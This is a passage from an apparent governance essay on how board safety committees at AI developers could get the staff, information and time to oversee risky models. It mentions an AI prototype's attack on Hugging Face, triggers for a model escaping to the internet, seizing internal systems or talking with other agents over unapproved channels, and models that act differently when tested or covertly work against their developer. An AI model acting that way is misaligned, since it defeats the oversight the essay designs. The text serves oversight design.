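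Money and staff didn't guarantee the board good information. In October 2021 it complained that Facebook (now Meta) had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave some prominent users' posts extra review. The board's staff worked outside the company and could see only what the company gave them. The board's first expedited decisions, in December 2023, took 12 days, which would be slow for an AI incident. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

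### Full-time and professional directors

In *Reinventing the Outside Director* (1991), law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman proposed a full-time profession of outside directors. Institutional investors such as pension funds would recruit people whose only job was to sit on about six boards each. A director working 225 days a year could give each board about 37 days, more than the average bank director declares but less than directors of the largest banks declare. Holding six commercial seats would also normally exceed the EU's directorship limit.

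The proposal for professional directors was mainly meant to make directors depend on investors, rather than managers, for their next board seat. That might not be an improvement at a frontier AI developer, where investors may want models released sooner. A charity or trust could recruit the directors instead, as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust already can for many of the seats on their companies' boards.

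Robert Pozen, a former investment executive, put more weight on expertise. In *The Case for Professional Boards* (2010), he recommended boards of seven with six independent directors, most of whom knew the industry. They would spend at least two days a month on the role, on top of regular meetings. He pointed to Citigroup, where only one of 16 independent directors had worked in financial services before the financial crisis. He expected many of his proposed directors to be retired executives. Frontier AI is too young to have many retired executives, and people who have left the leading companies often still own shares in them.

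*Board 3.0* (2019), by Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, proposes that public companies add a few directors like those private equity firms put on the boards of companies they buy. Those directors have a large financial stake and analysts to support them. In a public company, they would sit on an ordinary board, and an internal office of analysts would help them test management's strategy. Analysts would also suit a safety committee, but a financial stake would be a problem. Members of OpenAI's SSC are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests on safety matters, and paying them in stock would make that rule harder to follow.

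Giving analysts to only some directors might also split the board. The other directors could start deferring to colleagues who know far more, leaving two or three people on a board of seven to check on the company.

Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson made the most far-reaching proposal. They argued in *Boards-R-Us* (2014), and later in a book, that a company should be able to hire a firm to act as its board, much as it hires a law firm. The firm could move specialists onto a problem within hours, and its reputation with other clients would suffer if it failed. Delaware law does not allow this because it requires every director to be a natural person.

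Changing the law would leave a conflict over fees, since a firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason not to annoy the client. Frontier AI has few clients, so a lost one would be hard to replace. A firm that served two of them would also know both companies' secrets, which AI companies already worry about with outside evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring people who work inside one company from working at another at the same time.

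A more basic objection to all these proposals is that directors who spend every day at a company will help make its decisions, and may then be reluctant to find fault with them. A part-time director who took no part in a team's decision to restart an evaluation can question it without criticising herself.

### Pay and independence

Overseers who depend on a company for income may hesitate to use their powers against it. Ivan Brick, Oded Palmon and John Wald found some support for this worry in a 2006 study of American companies. Companies that paid their directors unusually well also tended to pay their chief executives unusually well, and these companies later performed worse. The researchers suspected cronyism. But Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, in *Do directors perform for pay?* (2008), found that directors were less likely to have poor attendance when they were paid more per meeting,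 so higher pay does seem to increase effort somewhat.

Anthropic pays each trustee $400,000 a year. That fee would make up 57% of total income for someone who earns $300,000 elsewhere, but only about 4% for a chief executive who earns $10 million. The people least likely to be influenced by a fee therefore tend to have the least time, and a full-time overseer would normally depend on it for her whole salary.

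An overseer who is unpaid or has few staff depends on managers for nearly all her information. OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices* says that company leadership briefs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on the safety evaluations for major releases. Even if these briefings are honest, managers still choose the topics.

Past failures support both sides. Directors at Lehman and on OpenAI's 2022–2023 board lacked information that managers had, and no rule about pay would have given it to them. Silicon Valley Bank's directors knew that supervisors were worried and still did not hold managers to account. Critics of well-paid overseers would expect this, although the inquiry did not blame the directors' fees.

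On balance, a company gains more than it risks by paying overseers for their time, provided that managers can't use the pay as leverage. To prevent that, an overseer could serve one fixed term of several years, with fees that continue if the company removes her early. She would own no company stock and, for some time after her term, take no job there. Anthropic's trustees already hold no stock, but they serve one-year terms, so a trustee who wants to keep her fee must satisfy her fellow trustees, who consult the company. A contract can't similarly protect an overseer from managers who leave things out of what they tell her.

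### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed them for this industry in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). The auditors would be independent of senior managers and report directly to the board, usually through a committee. They could also hear concerns from staff who did not want to go to their own manager.

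A safety team builds the monitoring system and responds to its alarms, while an auditor would take a batch of closed alarms, find out who saw each one and check whether the decision followed the company's rules. An auditor doing this at OpenAI in the first days of July 2026 might have found the alarm of 27 June and could then have asked why nobody more senior had heard about it.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows people down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is limited by auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI, which has few agreed standards. An auditor can check whether staff followed a procedure but may have no accepted test of whether the procedure is any good. To guard against capture, the board committee, not the chief executive, would have to hire the head of audit, set her pay and approve any dismissal.

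### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it wanted to do such work itself, but the incident supports it.

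Six days later, Anthropic named its first evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter urging that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

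METR, which takes no money from AI companies, got much wider access to Anthropic in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

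OpenAI's first four assessors started later and on narrower terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access. The table shows what some of the evaluators do and who hears about it.

| Evaluator | Work | Who gets the findings |
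|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people assessing risks, incidents and practices | The public. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | The public, if Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for models that covertly work against their developer | The public, in two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
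| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | The public, with redactions. The SSC gets the full version |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Studying the inner workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's terms matter most to part-time overseers because its staff can take disputes about access directly to the SSC, and the committee will receive their complete findings. OpenAI doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal prototype caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the unpublished findings may be the most important ones, and the SSC would be the only body above OpenAI's managers sure to see them. Its members will need time to read those findings or someone to read them on their behalf.

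Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict editorial control over publication as late as 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its talks, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. According to terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. A board committee should insist on hearing what the employee said, even if Apollo can't publish it, because an informal remark may be the first sign of trouble.

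Evaluators provide specialists who have time for the work, but only for as long as the agreement lasts. At Anthropic's recent rate of release, a six-week pilot would cover two new system cards. Outsiders who arrive after an incident also start slowly. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack but spent six over three visits, and they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

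Staff, advisers and full-time roles also can't remove the uncertainty that overseers have to judge. Alex Mallen of Redwood said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that researchers can infer much from results about settings they didn't test. A committee with excellent reports might still have to decide on weak evidence whether to release a model.

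### The accord's board committee

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, has four layers: controls within the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The committee is to "oversee and receive reports from" the other three layers and ensure that problems get fixed (text reproduced in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

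This reporting line is sensible because managers would not be the only people to hear that their controls had failed. However, the accord is voluntary, and it does not name a common auditor or specify how to test a model. At Anthropic, the safety and risk committee seems the natural recipient of such reports. The trust does not fit the description because it is not a board committee. The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board rather than the company's, but it has more power over releases than the accord provides for.

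The accord also gives these committees more to read without providing anyone to help them with it. Suppose a committee receives a short internal report every month and four outside assessments a year. If each internal report takes a member three hours and each assessment takes six, including questions, the extra work would come to 60 hours a year. That would add about a fifth to the roughly 300 hours that an Anthropic director needs on moderate assumptions.

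### AI tools that read for directors

AI models can read these documents in minutes. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they had to give most of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A director with an hour before a meeting would be less likely to notice the mistakes than an expert like Greenblatt, who knew what to look for.

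A company's own model is often the most capable one its directors can lawfully use to read confidential papers, but its training could unintentionally lead it to describe the company's safety work too favorably. A competitor's model would avoid that problem, but the directors would have to send the papers to the competitor's servers. They could instead protect the papers by running a freely downloadable model on the committee's own machines, though it would usually be less capable.

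To test a model that reads reports for a committee, staff might insert 20 known faults into old reports and count how many it flags. If it flags 18, its measured success rate is 90%, but the test is so small that the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The model might also recognise the altered reports as a test and check them more carefully than real ones.

A second model helps less than it appears to. If two models each miss 10% of problems independently, only 1% of problems will get past both. If the second model also misses half of what the first misses, perhaps because developers trained both on similar text, 5% will. Directors can safely use these tools to find pages worth reading, but they should not treat a summary that lists no problems as evidence that nothing is wrong.

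### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Hours | Information | Judgment | Speed | Main cost in independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board support staff | Many | Wide, if they can enter the company's systems | Advice only | Hours, with someone on call | Members rely on what staff select |
| Advisers hired for one question | Some | What the company shows them | Strong on that question | Days or weeks | They may want repeat work |
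| Full-time directors | Many | Wide | Strong, with a vote | Hours | The company may be their main income |
| Internal auditors | Many | Wide, mostly after the event | Strong on procedures | Weeks | They are company employees |
| Embedded evaluators | Many, for a limited period | Deep, within agreed limits | Strong on technical questions | Weeks or months | The company chooses them |
| AI reading tools | Almost unlimited | Whatever the documents contain | Weak | Minutes | The company may have built the model |

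Only full-time directors add both hours and a vote, but they are also the most likely to become managers. Adding board support staff avoids that risk because the voting members stay out of the company's daily work. Of the people in the table, only staff work solely for the committee, so they are the natural choice to read what the auditors and evaluators send.

### A staffing plan for one safety committee

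The following illustrative plan is for a committee of five part-time members with the power to hold back a model, at a company that releases about as many models as Anthropic. No company has adopted the plan, and the salaries are rough assumptions.

| Role | People | Main work | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 5 | The chair gives 100 days a year and the others 50 each | $1.2 million |
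| Head of the committee's office | 1 | Decides with the chair what members read, and runs the on-call rota | $0.9 million |
| Technical analysts | 3 | Check evaluations and safeguards, and repeat some tests | $3 million |
| Incident analysts | 2 | Follow the incident log and re-examine closed alarms | $1.4 million |
| Lawyer | 1 | Advises on the committee's powers and on disputes over access | $0.6 million |
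| Secretary | 1 | Keeps the minutes and tracks whether managers do what they promised | $0.25 million |
| Outside experts | As needed | Answer questions that the staff can't | $1.5 million |
| Computing and secure equipment | | Repeats tests and runs the committee's own reading tools | $1 million |
| **Total** | **8 staff, 5 members** | | **$9.85 million** |

This total is about 0.02% of Anthropic's annual revenue and less than the trust's annual funding, if both are annualized from the first nine months of 2026. Recruitment would be harder than finding the money, because AI companies pay good researchers partly in stock, which the committee's staff could not hold. If analysts cost twice as much as assumed, the total would rise to almost $13 million.

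Each member's 50 days are close to the 410 hours an SSC member would need to read and question the safety material carefully. Each member would keep ten of those days free for emergencies. At least two of the five members should be able to judge a technical evaluation without help, so that the committee can tell when its own analysts are wrong.

The three analysts have about 5,400 working hours a year between them. If each of them read every system card and Risk Report carefully, that would take about 400 of those hours in total. They would spend the rest asking engineers questions, attending tests and checking results.

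Incident analysts could easily have more work than they can handle. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim, but reading 80 case files at two hours each would take 160 hours, more than half the time a typical director needs for the whole job.

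Alarms that staff have already closed are a bigger problem. If the two analysts spent half their time on these, at 30 minutes per alarm, they could re-examine 3,600 a year. If staff closed 36,000 a year and one was an important warning, a random sample of 3,600 would have a 10% chance of including it. The analysts should therefore concentrate on alarms from the most capable models and from tests run with safeguards switched off.

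**Access.** The staff would be able to:

- read incident records, monitoring alarms, evaluation results and the safety teams' internal messages, without asking first;
- interview any employee without a manager present;
- attend any meeting that decides whether to start, stop or resume a risky test;
- receive the outside evaluators' full reports when the company does.

The staff would not need customer data or copies of the models. These rights go further than those OpenAI's assessors have, but the staff would owe the company confidentiality and would publish nothing on their own.

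The chair hires the head of the office, and only a committee vote can dismiss her. She hires everyone else. The committee agrees the office's budget for three years at a time, so managers can't cut it after a disagreement. The head of internal audit also reports to the committee. Staff may not join the company for two years after leaving the office, which will deter some good candidates.

**Triggers for an emergency meeting.** Managers must tell the on-call member of staff within two hours, and the committee must meet within 24, if:

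- a model reaches the internet or another organisation's systems without permission;
- a model takes control of an internal system, or staff find agents communicating through a channel that nobody approved;
- managers want to resume a test or training run that they stopped for safety reasons;
- an outside organisation reports an attack that may involve the company's models;
- the company refuses something that an auditor, an evaluator or the committee's staff need;
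- the company plans to dismiss someone who works on safety or on an incident investigation.

The committee needs three of its five members for a quorum. If each has an 80% chance of being free on a given day, independently of the others, it can meet 94% of the time. On a holiday weekend, when each might have only a 50% chance, it can meet half the time. Because the committee can't always meet, one member is always on duty and can order a 72-hour halt alone. Each member is on duty for about ten weeks a year and must be able to step away from her other job during those weeks.

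At OpenAI in 2026, the second trigger would have led to a meeting on 4 or 5 July, and the third to another before the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. The first might have applied as early as 26 May, if staff had understood what they had noticed. The plan benefits from hindsight, and the next incident may match none of the triggers, so any two members, or the head of the office, could also call a meeting for any reason.

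Managers could reasonably complain that eight more people asking questions will slow the safety team down, and that any of them might leak a secret. Members may also start to accept whatever their own staff tell them. The chair could limit this by letting analysts send her dissenting notes without going through the head of the office. Every member should still read a few documents in full.

A company could start smaller by hiring just the two incident analysts and one technical analyst, for about $2.4 million a year. They would not help members much in judging a difficult evaluation, but they would have had a fair chance of finding the 27 June alarm.
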